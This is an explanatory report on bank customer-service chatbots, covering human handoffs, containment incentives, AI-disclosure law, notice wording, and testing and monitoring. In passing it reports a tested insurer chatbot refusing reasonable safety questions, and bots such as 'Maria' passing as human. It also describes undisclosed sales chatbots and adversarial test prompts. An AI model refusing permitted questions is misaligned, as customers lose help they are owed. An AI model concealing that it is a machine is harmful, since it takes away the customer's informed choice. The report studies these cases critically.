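The software should choose an agent who speaks the language the customer is using now, not the language in her account settings. If she is using Spanish and no Spanish-speaking agent is free, the software can tell her how long she would wait for one and offer an interpreter in the meantime.

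The agent also needs authority, which here means access to the opt-in record and the power to refund the fee. If the agent can only forward the case to another department, the customer faces a second handoff.

A handover only helps if someone answers, so before the transfer the assistant should tell the customer whether anyone is on duty and how long the wait is, and offer to book a callback. Consumer Reports adds that when the system breaks down, customers should be able to reach all core account functions through a channel that does not depend on AI, without first going through the failed system. A phone number that leads back to the same assistant would not meet this requirement.

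A handoff can fail often even when each part of it usually works. If identity, transcript, language, authority and staffing each work for 90% of customers, independently of one another, all five work for only 59%. A firm should therefore measure each part and also follow a sample of customers from their first message to the end of the case.

### Containment targets and suppliers' prices

A manager with a containment target has a reason to weaken the triggers, because every handoff counts against the target, even when the decision rule calls for it. If a bank's triggers correctly send 20% of conversations to staff and its target is 85% containment, the manager can meet the target only by keeping a quarter of those conversations from reaching staff.

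The easiest way to do that is to let them give up, which, as Brinsa points out, the firm's dashboard records as a win.

In 2023 the CFPB found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, which it described as a cost-effective alternative to human service. The saving from each conversation handled without a person is small. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) cites an estimate of up to $0.70 per interaction. At that rate, a $400 error cancels the savings from about 570 conversations if the firm bears the loss, but the firm still saves money if the customer bears it.

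Containment is useful for planning staff numbers, but the share of customers whose problem is still solved a week later is a better target. The firm can count a problem as unsolved if the customer left without explanation, unless a sample of follow-up calls suggests otherwise.

Suppliers' pricing can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to avoid handoffs. If the supplier charges for every conversation, the firm pays twice for a handoff, once for the software and once for the human agent. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk and its competitors Salesforce and Genesys are also building handoffs into their AI products.

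If the supplier charges a hypothetical $1.50 per conversation and a handoff takes $5 of an agent's time, a handoff under the older arrangement costs the firm $6.50, which is $5 more than a conversation the assistant completes alone. If the supplier waives its fee for handoffs, each one costs the firm $5 and the difference falls to $3.50. The firm then has less reason to resist handoffs, but the supplier loses $1.50 on each one and may also have written the default triggers for them.

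The contract also has to cover conversations that customers abandon. If the fee is due whenever no human joins, the supplier earns as much from a customer who gives up as from one who gets help. A firm can instead agree to pay only when the customer confirms that the problem is solved or the account shows that it is.

### Customers who want to skip the assistant

Some customers want a person from the start, and experience gives them a reason. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, compared with 79% to 87% for agents. Chatbot users did have shorter waits: 77% to 79% waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who had dealt with an agent. The two groups may have had different problems, so the gap in resolution rates may not be due to ability alone.

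Further experiments then tested how people weigh speed against the risk of failure. In the main one, 597 people chose repeatedly between waiting in line for an agent who always succeeded and using a chatbot that was available at once but failed with a known probability. If the chatbot failed, they had to join a line for an agent. Participants had to sit through three of their 33 choices in real time, which gave them a reason to avoid long waits.

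For example, an agent might take 40 seconds in all, while a chatbot takes 20 seconds and works 75% of the time. If each failure adds another 40 seconds, the chatbot route takes 30 seconds on average. Even when the chatbot route was faster on average, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if everyone had minimised their time. Kagan and colleagues call this *gatekeeper aversion*, a reluctance to start with a stage that may fail and end in a transfer.

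People are reluctant partly because they dislike transfers themselves. In one version, the researchers removed the labels and all uncertainty, so the second route always had two stages of known length. Participants chose it 4.47 times in 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long, whereas people who cared only about total time would have chosen it 5.5 times. Participants chose the two-stage route even less often when its outcome was uncertain.

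The word "chatbot" mattered less, significantly reducing use only when waits were long. When both routes performed identically and differed only in who served the customer first, 49 of 100 people chose the human.

The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) reports a less favourable result for bots. Noah Castelo and his team randomly assigned people to deal with humans or chatbots, then surveyed them. Customers reacted worse to bots even when the bots worked as well as humans, although a far faster bot overcame this. The findings are compatible, since people may be as willing to use a bot as a person and still like the experience less.

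Kagan and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the reluctance, on another 427 people. Showing the average total wait for each route raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, use was five to ten percentage points higher for a chatbot that told users when it could not solve a problem than for one that always proposed a solution, at least where the chatbot saved time.

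In a staffing model based on these choices, customers the chatbot had failed to help waited 10% less for an agent than those who had gone straight to the queue. This shorter wait cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%, and all three measures together cut them by up to 19.7%. These savings are calculated rather than observed, and they shrink when queues are very short or very long.

Bank customers are probably more reluctant to use a chatbot than the participants in these experiments, who waited seconds and risked no money. Doubling the waits lowered chatbot use by 4.4 points, so people may be even more reluctant when they face a wait of fifteen minutes and are disputing a payment.

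### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, misjudged how many people it needed to support an assistant. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

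Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union disputed this, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

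The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's admission that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased. The bank apologised and let the staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy.

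Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. If each agent spends 30 hours a week on calls, 45 agents provide 1,350 hours. Losing 2,000 calls would free that much time only if each call lasted about 40 minutes, and the calls a bot can take over are probably among the shortest.

The dispute was about staffing and produced no evidence on whether the bot's answers were right. But the cuts would have made customers wait longer. A bank that counts calls avoided can easily overestimate how much work the bot has saved, because the remaining calls take longer. Klarna also had to hire people again after putting too much weight on cost.

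### On request, or only after a failure

Lawmakers can require firms to let customers reach a person whenever they ask, or only after the assistant has failed to help. The experiments on gatekeeper aversion support the second option, because they suggest that many customers would otherwise skip an assistant that could have helped them.

A rule that requires a handover when the assistant fails is hard to apply because someone has to decide when it has failed. If the software decides, it will miss failures when its confidence estimate is wrong, and the firm saves money when failures are missed. If the customer decides, she can say the assistant has failed after one reply, so the rule in effect lets her reach a person on request after one extra step.

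Supervisors could in principle check whether firms recognise failures properly, but US banks are unlikely to face many such checks. According to Protect Borrowers, the CFPB planned only a few dozen examinations in 2026, all virtual. If customers have a right to reach a person on request, outsiders can more easily check whether firms comply.

The 2026 research that New York City cited against doom loops came from Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, leads the center with the law professor Lev Menand. Documented doom loops are a good reason to ban them, but researchers would need a random sample of conversations, including those that customers abandoned, to estimate how many customers a general right to reach a person would help. Firms hold those records.

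On balance, the evidence favours giving customers the right to a person on request. Firms can still persuade customers to try the assistant first by showing accurate waiting times, saying what the assistant cannot do, and giving a faster queue to customers it fails to help. In the experiments, the first two measures worked without keeping anyone from a human agent. The other triggers for handover are still needed for customers who don't ask for a person.

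None of these studies compared customers under the two rules, so the evidence is indirect. Where the law allows, a bank could test them in alternate weeks, showing the button for an agent from the start one week and only after two failed answers the next. It could then compare waiting times, problems solved and the number of people who gave up. Alternating by week is better than splitting customers into two groups, because the groups would share a queue and each rule would affect waits under the other.

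## What customers are told about the assistant, and what it changes

A customer who thinks she is already talking to a person has no reason to ask for one. What the bank tells her about its assistant therefore affects whether she uses her right to a human agent. It also affects smaller decisions, such as whether to type her account number or double-check an answer.

A bank can tell her five different things, and may do well on one and badly on another:

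- that she is dealing with a machine
- what the machine can and cannot do
- where a particular answer comes from
- what happens to the conversation afterwards
- how to reach a person

In the EU, the AI Act's transparency rule for chatbots covers only telling customers that they are dealing with an AI, while data protection law covers what happens to the conversation. Consumer law also affects what customers are told, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. Customers must have access to a firm's postal address, phone number and email address, so a chatbot cannot be the only way to contact it. The firm should say which languages its chatbot can use and, if it translates automatically, how accurate the translation is likely to be. It should also tell customers if they can keep a dated record of the chat.

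### Drafting the notice

Few people will read a long notice before asking about a $35 fee, so the opening should contain only what the customer needs at the start. These examples are hypothetical:

| | Poor notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "Hi, I'm Maria! I can help with all your banking needs. By chatting, you accept our terms." | "I'm an AI system, not a person. I can look up fees and refund some of them, but I can't decide disputes. We keep chats for two years, so please don't type your PIN. For a person, type 'agent' (weekdays, 8 to 6)." |
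| Voice | A chime, then: "Thanks for calling! It's Maria from the virtual team. How can I make your day better?" | "This is an AI system, not a person. We record calls. To speak to a person, say 'agent'. The wait is about six minutes. How can I help?" |

The better notices take about ten seconds to read or hear. The voice notice leaves out what the assistant cannot do, because a caller can't skim. The assistant can explain a limit when it becomes relevant, such as when the caller wants to dispute a fee.

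Both notices have to change with the circumstances. After six o'clock, they should say when agents will be back. If the overdraft customer sees the English notice and then writes in Spanish, the assistant should repeat it in Spanish, starting with "Soy un sistema de IA, no una persona."

A chatbot should show the source of each answer next to it. A customer who reads "Your account shows no consent to overdraft fees" knows which record the bank checked and can challenge it if it is wrong, but she has nothing to check if she reads only "Our policy is not to refund this fee." The bank's software should produce the source line from its log of searches and account look-ups, because a model that writes its own citations may name a document it never used.

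### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this requirement. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines on 20 July, before the translations were ready, because the transparency obligations would apply less than two weeks later.

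The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank is a provider if it builds its own assistant, or if it modifies a supplier's system (with new training data, for example) and runs it under the bank's name. If the bank uses a supplier's finished product unchanged, the supplier has to build in the notice. A company that supplies only the underlying language model has no duty under Article 50(1), though the Commission encourages it to help.

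The article covers AI systems that interact directly with people. It doesn't cover simple rule-based replies, so an old keyword chatbot may need no notice, whereas New York City's proposed rule would cover even phone menus. Under the article, human agents who use AI to help write to customers don't have to disclose it, provided they properly review the replies and send them as the customer's main contact. A bank must still tell customers about the AI if its staff are merely able to step in.

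A provider may leave out the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It argues that people may know chatbots exist without recognising one when they use it. The provider must also consider everyone likely to use the system, including older people and people with disabilities. A coding tool for professional developers or an internal assistant for trained staff can qualify. The Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that do not qualify, so a bank should assume its assistant needs a notice.

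Customers must have the information by the start of the first interaction, and the Commission expects it at the start of each session. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, insurance, health advice and complaints handling. The assistant must also identify itself whenever a customer asks what it is or seems confused about it.

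Both poor notices in the table would fail. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and human-like presentation that may mislead. On the phone, a tone cannot replace a spoken statement. "This system uses LLMs" is also not enough, because it names a technology without telling the customer that no person is answering.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Anyone may complain to the supervising authority, but a customer who mistakes the assistant's voice for a person's won't know she has anything to complain about. Authorities will therefore probably have to call the banks themselves to check for violations.

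### How Polish banks prepared

The new duty changed little for large banks that already labelled their chatbots. Experts at VeloBank said that most large banks already had clear chatbot notices and let customers contact staff, according to *Voicebot nie będzie mógł udawać konsultanta. AI Act zmienia bankowość* (2026), an article published in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita eight days after the rules took effect. Karol Tajduś of Bank Pekao described the change as a definite end to bots that could pass as human advisers.

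Bank Millennium told the newspaper that the information could appear in voice or text messages, in terms and conditions, or as labels in digital channels. Under the Commission's guidance, terms and conditions may supplement a notice in the chat but cannot replace it.

For Article 50(1), the guidelines do address whether a bank must label an email that AI drafts in reply to a complaint and an employee approves and sends, although the article concludes that banks have no clear guidance and must work out what to do themselves. The bank need not tell the customer about the AI if the employee properly reviewed the reply and sent it as the customer's main contact. The guidelines are less clear about what counts as a proper review. An employee who approves 200 drafts an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read a complaint, let alone check the reply.

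Rzeczpospolita overstates the AI Act when it says that the Act gives bank customers the right to switch to a human consultant at any time. Article 50 includes no such right, and Inside Privacy notes that EU consumers have no general right to human contact across all sectors. Polish bank customers have only the narrower right in the directive on distance selling of financial services. A bank that repeated the newspaper's claim in its chat window would be promising more than the law requires, and would have to keep that promise.

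### From intent to deceive to the reasonable person

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity. It applies only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

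Those conditions exclude most customer service. If a bank's chatbot poses as "Maria" and tells a customer that her overdraft fee stands, it is not selling her anything. Even if it were, a prosecutor would have to prove that the bank intended to deceive her, and the bank could reply that it had only chosen a friendly name.

A newer California law requires operators of companion chatbots to provide a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot is human. The June 2026 version of AB 1609 applied the same test to customer service chatbots. Under this test, a prosecutor needs only the chatbot and its presentation as evidence, not the company's internal emails.

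The EU starts from the opposite default, since the provider must give notice unless it can show that the machine is obvious. Of the four cases here, this changes the result only for the language model with a robot icon:

| Case (no notice given) | 2018 bot law | Reasonable-person test | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria", with a photo, answers a question about a fee | Not covered | Breach | Breach |
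| "Maria" sells insurance and describes it accurately | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| A language model with a robot icon answers a question about a fee | Not covered | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A keyword menu sends fixed replies | Not covered unless it deceives to sell | Probably no breach | Not covered |

The reasonable-person test will protect some customers less well as people get used to chatbots. A reasonable person may come to assume that any chat window is automated, and firms could then stop giving notice. Customers who do not assume this, many of them probably older, would lose a notice they still need. The Commission's narrow reading of "obvious" avoids this problem but requires some notices that most customers find unnecessary.

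### Whether disclosure costs firms business

The best-known evidence that it does comes from sales calls made before language models were common. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive highly structured calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

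Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the chatbot's identity before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. If an undisclosed chatbot would sell to 50 customers in a thousand, a disclosed one would sell to about ten.

This probably overstates the downside for customer service today. The company was calling people who had not asked for anything and lost nothing by hanging up, whereas the overdraft customer contacted the bank herself and wants her $35 back. Luo and colleagues also found a smaller effect among customers who had experience with AI, as far more people do now. In the waiting experiments by Kagan and colleagues, the word "chatbot" clearly put people off only when waits were long, though participants had no money at stake.

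A firm could still object that disclosure triggers a prejudice against chatbots. Customers in the sales experiment saw the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was objectively competent. On this view, disclosure led customers to turn down a product that some of them would have wanted.

But a sale does not show that the customer was better off, and some of the lost buyers may have avoided insurance or a loan they did not need. More importantly, if four in five buyers would refuse once they know a machine is calling, it matters to them, and a firm that profits by hiding it makes that choice for them. Customers are entitled to decide how much to reveal, how far to trust a sales pitch and whether to insist on a person, even when a machine would serve them just as well.

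Luo and colleagues suggest disclosing late in the conversation, which reduced the loss. Article 50 rules this out in the EU because it requires disclosure by the start of the first interaction. A firm can more honestly reduce the loss by making the assistant faster, saying what it does well and offering a person straight away.

### What customers already believe

In two surveys, more people trusted their bank than trusted AI. Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 US bank customers and found that 79% trusted information on their bank's website, while 46% trusted generative AI tools to give accurate banking recommendations. In a TD Bank survey of 2,504 US adults in February 2026, 85% trusted their bank as a source of information and 62% trusted AI, according to EMARKETER's *Banks still beat AI on consumer trust*.

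Respondents rated banks and AI separately, so the figures don't establish EMARKETER's conclusion that AI inside a bank's own app is the safest choice for trust. A notice reading "This is your bank's AI system" combines a name people trust with a technology many of them doubt, and either could affect their trust more. Crosman (2026) reports in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* that experts think banks still have work to do to make their chatbots credible.

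Some of the doubts suggest what a notice should cover. In the Deloitte survey, 72% of customers were concerned about sharing financial information with AI tools, so a bank should say who receives the chat and whether anyone trains models on it. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds many bank customers use gen AI, but don’t trust it* (2026), 64% worried that the tools might favour certain banks' products. A bank's assistant may well recommend only that bank's products, and should say so.

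Customers are even more wary of assistants that act for them. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 56% to 74% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable with agentic AI, depending on which of five possible uses they were asked about. A bank whose assistant can move money should therefore tell customers which actions need their approval.

People can also trust AI too much. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or might buy them within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the UK's deposit and investment protection scheme or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. EconoTimes reports that in a separate survey of 5,026 consumers in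 April, only 40% correctly said there was no formal route to redress after investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

These mistakes concern general-purpose chatbots, whereas customers can take a complaint about their bank's own assistant to the ombudsman. Jessica Rusu of the FCA has asked the providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". A bank could state in its own notice that its complaints procedure covers the assistant's answers. Otherwise, customers who have learned that chatbots offer no protection may not complain to their bank, even though it owes them protection.

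### Whether a notice protects customers from wrong answers

Telling a customer that she is dealing with a machine lets her ask for a person, but it may not make her more careful with the machine's answers. It could make her less careful if, as the court in Hamm thought, many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers. Customers in the sales experiment, however, thought the chatbot knew less when they were told it was a chatbot. That experiment measured purchases and the surveys measured opinions, so neither shows how often people act on a wrong answer after reading a notice.

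A general warning that AI can be wrong probably adds little, because most people already know this. In the FCA's survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on its answers. Those figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the sample held both views.

Customers may not check a source even when the chatbot shows it to them. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer even though it linked to the correct policy.

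A general warning can also waste effort, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a warning leads one customer in five to check with an agent. If the agents always spot the mistake, they catch ten wrong answers but also check 190 right ones. At $8 a check, each error caught costs $160. That is worthwhile for a rejected $400 dispute, but not for a $35 fee.

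A specific warning can do better. Suppose the assistant adds "I could not confirm whether you agreed to overdraft fees" to 100 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones, and half of those customers check. They catch 15 errors in 50 checks, at about $27 per error caught. The overdraft customer also learns from the warning what to ask the agent. But if the assistant can identify such cases, it should often look up the consent record or hand over to an agent itself, rather than leave the customer to act on the warning.

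A bank can test its notices by randomly assigning them to paid volunteers, who use fictional accounts and receive a mixture of right and wrong answers. It should not plant wrong answers in real customers' chats. If 80% of volunteers normally act on a wrong answer, the bank needs about 290 people per notice for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. It should also count how many act on right answers, because a good notice would reduce reliance on wrong answers much more than on right ones. A notice that reduced both equally would only have made people less willing to use the assistant.

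## How firms turn duties into controls and records

Testing a notice or any other part of an assistant protects customers only if the bank decides beforehand which result would stop the release. Legal duties rarely specify that result. For example, Regulation E forbids a bank from charging an overdraft fee on a one-time debit card payment without the customer's consent, but it doesn't specify how many conversations about fees the bank should test or how many wrong answers should stop a release.

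The bank itself has to turn the duty into a requirement that someone can check, design a test, set a pass mark, and decide what happens if the assistant fails. After release, the bank looks for the same failure in live conversations and corrects what it finds.

The table applies these steps to the overdraft customer. The pass marks are invented for illustration. The duties come from different jurisdictions, so no bank would owe exactly this set to one customer.

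| | Duty | Requirement | Test | Pass mark (illustrative) | If it fails | Live check | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Regulation E: no fee on a one-time debit card payment without an opt-in | If the account shows no opt-in, say that no fee was due and start the refund | 300 fee questions on accounts with no opt-in | No wrong answers | Staff answer fee questions | Code lists every fee chat on an account with no opt-in where no refund followed | Refund the fee and explain the mistake |
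| Language fidelity | General duty not to mislead customers | The Spanish answer gives the same amount, conditions and next step as the English one | 300 matched questions | No major differences | Use only reviewed Spanish answers | A Spanish speaker reads 100 random fee chats a month | Send a corrected answer in Spanish |
| Escalation | California's AB 1609: an agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment | One request is enough, and the agent receives the chat record | 200 requests in varied words, across business hours | All recognised; 95% connected within 15 minutes, the rest offered appointments | Postpone the release | Software times every request | Call back the customers it missed |
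| Transparency | EU AI Act, Article 50(1): tell people they are dealing with AI | The notice appears before the first reply, in the customer's language | 100 new chats in both languages | All 100 correct | Postpone the release | Software logs the notice each customer saw | Fix the notice and repeat it in open chats |

The bank's wording of the requirement affects what testers check. If the bank writes only that the assistant must answer fee questions correctly, testers may check that it quotes $35 and stop there. If the requirement mentions the opt-in record, testers have to set up accounts without that record.

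The pass mark for accuracy is so strict that an assistant that makes an error in one conversation out of 500 would fail the test 45% of the time. The project team may then want to run the test again with new questions. This is reasonable if the team has fixed something, but otherwise a pass could be misleading. An assistant that is wrong 1% of the time passes about one attempt in 20, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The bank should therefore keep the results of every run, including the failures.

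### A method from before language models

Researchers had worked out much of this process for older chatbots. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) works through the development of a chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant, a system in which staff define the questions and write the replies in advance. It draws on a catalogue of 63 reusable practices for responsible AI. The team came from the Australian research agency CSIRO, the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian.

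The team assesses risks at each of six stages, from planning to monitoring. During planning, it asks whether the chatbot's purpose or name could offend anyone, and during monitoring, it asks whether it is measuring the wrong things.

The team also collects *ethical user stories*, short statements of what a particular kind of customer wants. In the study's example, an Indigenous person wants replies in both English and an Indigenous language. The team rewrites this story as a verifiable requirement that every response must come with several language options, including an Indigenous one. The team can trace the requirement back to the people who asked for it and forward to the code and test cases.

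The rewritten requirement is easy to check but leaves out part of what the customer needs. It doesn't specify which language to translate into, although Australia has many Indigenous languages, and it requires only that a translation exist. For the overdraft customer, a Spanish version would meet the requirement even if it omitted the opt-in rule. The study reports no test results, so it doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

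A requirement that applies to every response is much harder to verify when a language model writes the responses. A scripted chatbot with 700 replies in three languages has 2,100 texts, which a reviewer could read in 70 hours at two minutes each. An assistant that composes its own replies has no fixed set to review, so a bank can only estimate from a sample how often the assistant breaks the requirement.

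Corrections have also become less predictable. Editing one scripted reply leaves the others unchanged, but a new instruction to a language model about overdraft fees may also change how it answers questions about disputes, so the bank has to retest both. Lu and colleagues suggest reusing parts that have already passed a risk assessment. A scripted reply can be reused this way, but an instruction that worked with one language model may not work with the next.

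### Signing off and releasing in stages

Lu and colleagues found that the person who owns a chatbot often approves its release, and that organisations lack expertise in AI risks and rely heavily on project teams to assess their own work. The owner usually wants the chatbot to launch, so a bank could require a second signature from its head of complaints, who will have to deal with the consequences of a bad release.

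The bank remains responsible no matter who signs. Raymond Chan, head of enforcement at Hong Kong's bank supervisor, the HKMA, said the regulator would never accept the excuse that a machine caused a problem with a bank's internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

The approval record should identify the versions of the model, instructions and documents that the bank tested. It should also list the known failures and who accepted them, because a supervisor may later ask whether the bank missed a problem or knowingly accepted it.

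Lu and colleagues recommend giving a new version of an assistant to a small group of customers first, while the old version serves the rest. Suppose an assistant handles 25,000 conversations a week and a new version misinforms 2% of customers. A full release would misinform 500 people in the first week, but a release to 1% of customers would misinform five.

A small release can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in 250 conversations. The bank therefore needs to release the chatbot in several stages. It should choose the customers at random, because volunteers are probably more comfortable with technology than the customers most likely to have trouble.

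### Watching live conversations

After release, a firm's staff usually read some conversations chosen at random and others that software has flagged as suspicious. The firm must count errors in the two groups separately. If staff find three errors in 300 random conversations and 20 in 200 flagged ones, the best estimate of the overall error rate is 1%, from the random group. Combining the groups would give 4.6%, which is too high because flagged conversations are overrepresented.

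Reading a random sample of conversations will usually miss faults that affect few people, and so will a small release. Code can check every conversation, as in the accuracy row of the table, but only for failures the bank has anticipated.

Customer ratings are a weaker check. Lu and colleagues list user feedback and willingness to recommend the service among the usual measures, but warn that feedback may be biased. A customer may well give five stars to a quick, polite answer about her fee even if the answer is wrong.

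Consumer Reports asks for automatic alerts when usage, error rates or response times look abnormal. A sudden drop in fee questions, for instance, could mean customers are happier or the assistant has started classifying their questions as something else.

### When the supplier or the bank changes something

A supplier can replace the model after the assistant has passed every test. Aldridge and Krawciw ask who is then accountable for the results. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

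The best protection is a contract that keeps the bank on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. If the supplier refuses, the bank can ask the assistant the same 50 questions every day. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the expected number of errors would rise from about four a week to about 18, so the bank would probably notice within days. Consumer Reports also wants firms to log all changes to models, code and parameters, including the developers involved. The log should cover policy documents too, because a bank probably changes those more often than its model.

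Suppose the bank cuts its overdraft fee from $35 to $10 on 1 March. It has to update the English and Spanish fee schedules, the approved answers, and the model answers testers mark against. If it forgets the model answers, testers will mark the new, correct answer as wrong. For some weeks both amounts will be right, because a customer who asks in March about a February fee should hear $35.

One Hong Kong bank partly solved this problem while trying to make its model more accurate. According to HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), product names and similar details in the training data made the model less accurate, so the bank had it write placeholders that software could fill from a live database. With this design, a bank could change the fee in one place. It would still have to rewrite the surrounding text if the conditions changed, for example if it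 stopped charging for purchases under $20.

### What a tester can learn from outside

A bank that buys a finished assistant may see only its replies. A test in Singapore shows how much a firm can learn from those replies alone. The introduction to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation launched in February 2025. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Only five of the applications served people outside the organisation using them.

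One of the applications was a chatbot on an insurer's public website that gave safe-driving advice based on a document of about 200 pages. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the testing firm, Verify AI, did not know which version of the model the chatbot used or what guardrails the insurer had added, and could not see which passages the chatbot retrieved.

Verify AI used a language model to write 10,000 questions from the document, then compared the chatbot's answers and citations with the text. It also tested the chatbot with 100,000 questions about safe driving that the document might not answer, and 50,000 hostile prompts intended to provoke harmful replies. The work took the testers about 38 hours and the insurer's technical team eight hours, and cost less than £1,000 in model fees.

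The tests found frequent hallucinations, but Verify AI had difficulty confirming them or finding their cause without the retrieved passages. The chatbot also refused to answer reasonable questions about safety, and many of the answers scored as errors were refusals. The published account gives no rates, so "frequent" could mean 2% of answers or 20%.

Asking many questions took less effort than explaining the failures. If a chatbot gives the wrong stopping distance, it may have retrieved the wrong page or misread the right one, and these faults need different fixes. A bank should therefore require its supplier to provide the retrieved passages, the model version and the guardrails' decisions for every test conversation. The executive summary of AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* similarly advises firms to test intermediate steps as well as final outputs.

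A bank should also check what a supplier's own test report covers. Participants in the pilot rarely used standard test sets because the sets did not match their uses, though some used them to check external applications for harmful content. IMDA followed the pilot with a voluntary testing kit that initially covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and hostile attacks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. A supplier could pass in all four areas without testing handoffs, AI notices or differences between languages.

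The bank also cannot fully automate the testing. The pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

### Published results and plans in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) runs a generative AI sandbox where banks test systems in a controlled environment and get supervisory feedback. The first round covered 15 uses at ten banks, and the HKMA has published detailed descriptions of some of those uses.

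One bank built a chatbot that answers questions in English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. Staff hand-picked material from the bank's public websites and wrote questions and answers in English. In a trial, a small model performed unevenly across the three languages, so the bank generated both Chinese versions from the English set to balance the training data. The bank then tested the model on new questions, identified the subjects it handled badly, and wrote more examples about them.

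Using English as the single source makes corrections easier, but any mistake in the English text spreads to all three languages. Comparing the languages would not reveal it, so the bank also has to check the English against its actual terms.

The HKMA also describes how one bank tested its chatbot for bias. The bank asked the chatbot pairs of questions identical except for one personal detail, such as age or nationality. It hid that detail in the replies and compared more than 500 results for wording, meaning, clarity and tone. Another bank could use the same method to check whether older customers receive different answers about overdraft fees.

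These accounts of method are useful, but the HKMA gives no scores for either test. It reports that users rated 86% of generative AI outputs favourably, but that figure isn't specific to chatbots, and a favourable rating doesn't mean the answer was correct.

The bank HSBC (2025) made a stronger claim about its own trials in the sandbox, saying they had confirmed that a chatbot could feasibly handle customer interactions "without requiring escalation to human agents". HSBC published no test figures, and the trials used simulated situations, so the claim doesn't show how many problems the chatbot solved. With the claim, HSBC published a survey of more than 500 of its customers, 49% of whom expressed doubts about the accuracy of AI services.

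The second round included 27 uses from 20 banks (HKMA, 2025), and trials began in early 2026 (Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office). *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026) reports that the technical tests had ended by October with positive results, and that over 60% of the uses explored AI agents. On the same day, the HKMA announced a framework for responsible AI in banking, based on accountability, resilience and trust. HSBC called its trials, which included translation into sign language, successful but again gave no figures (信報, *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*).

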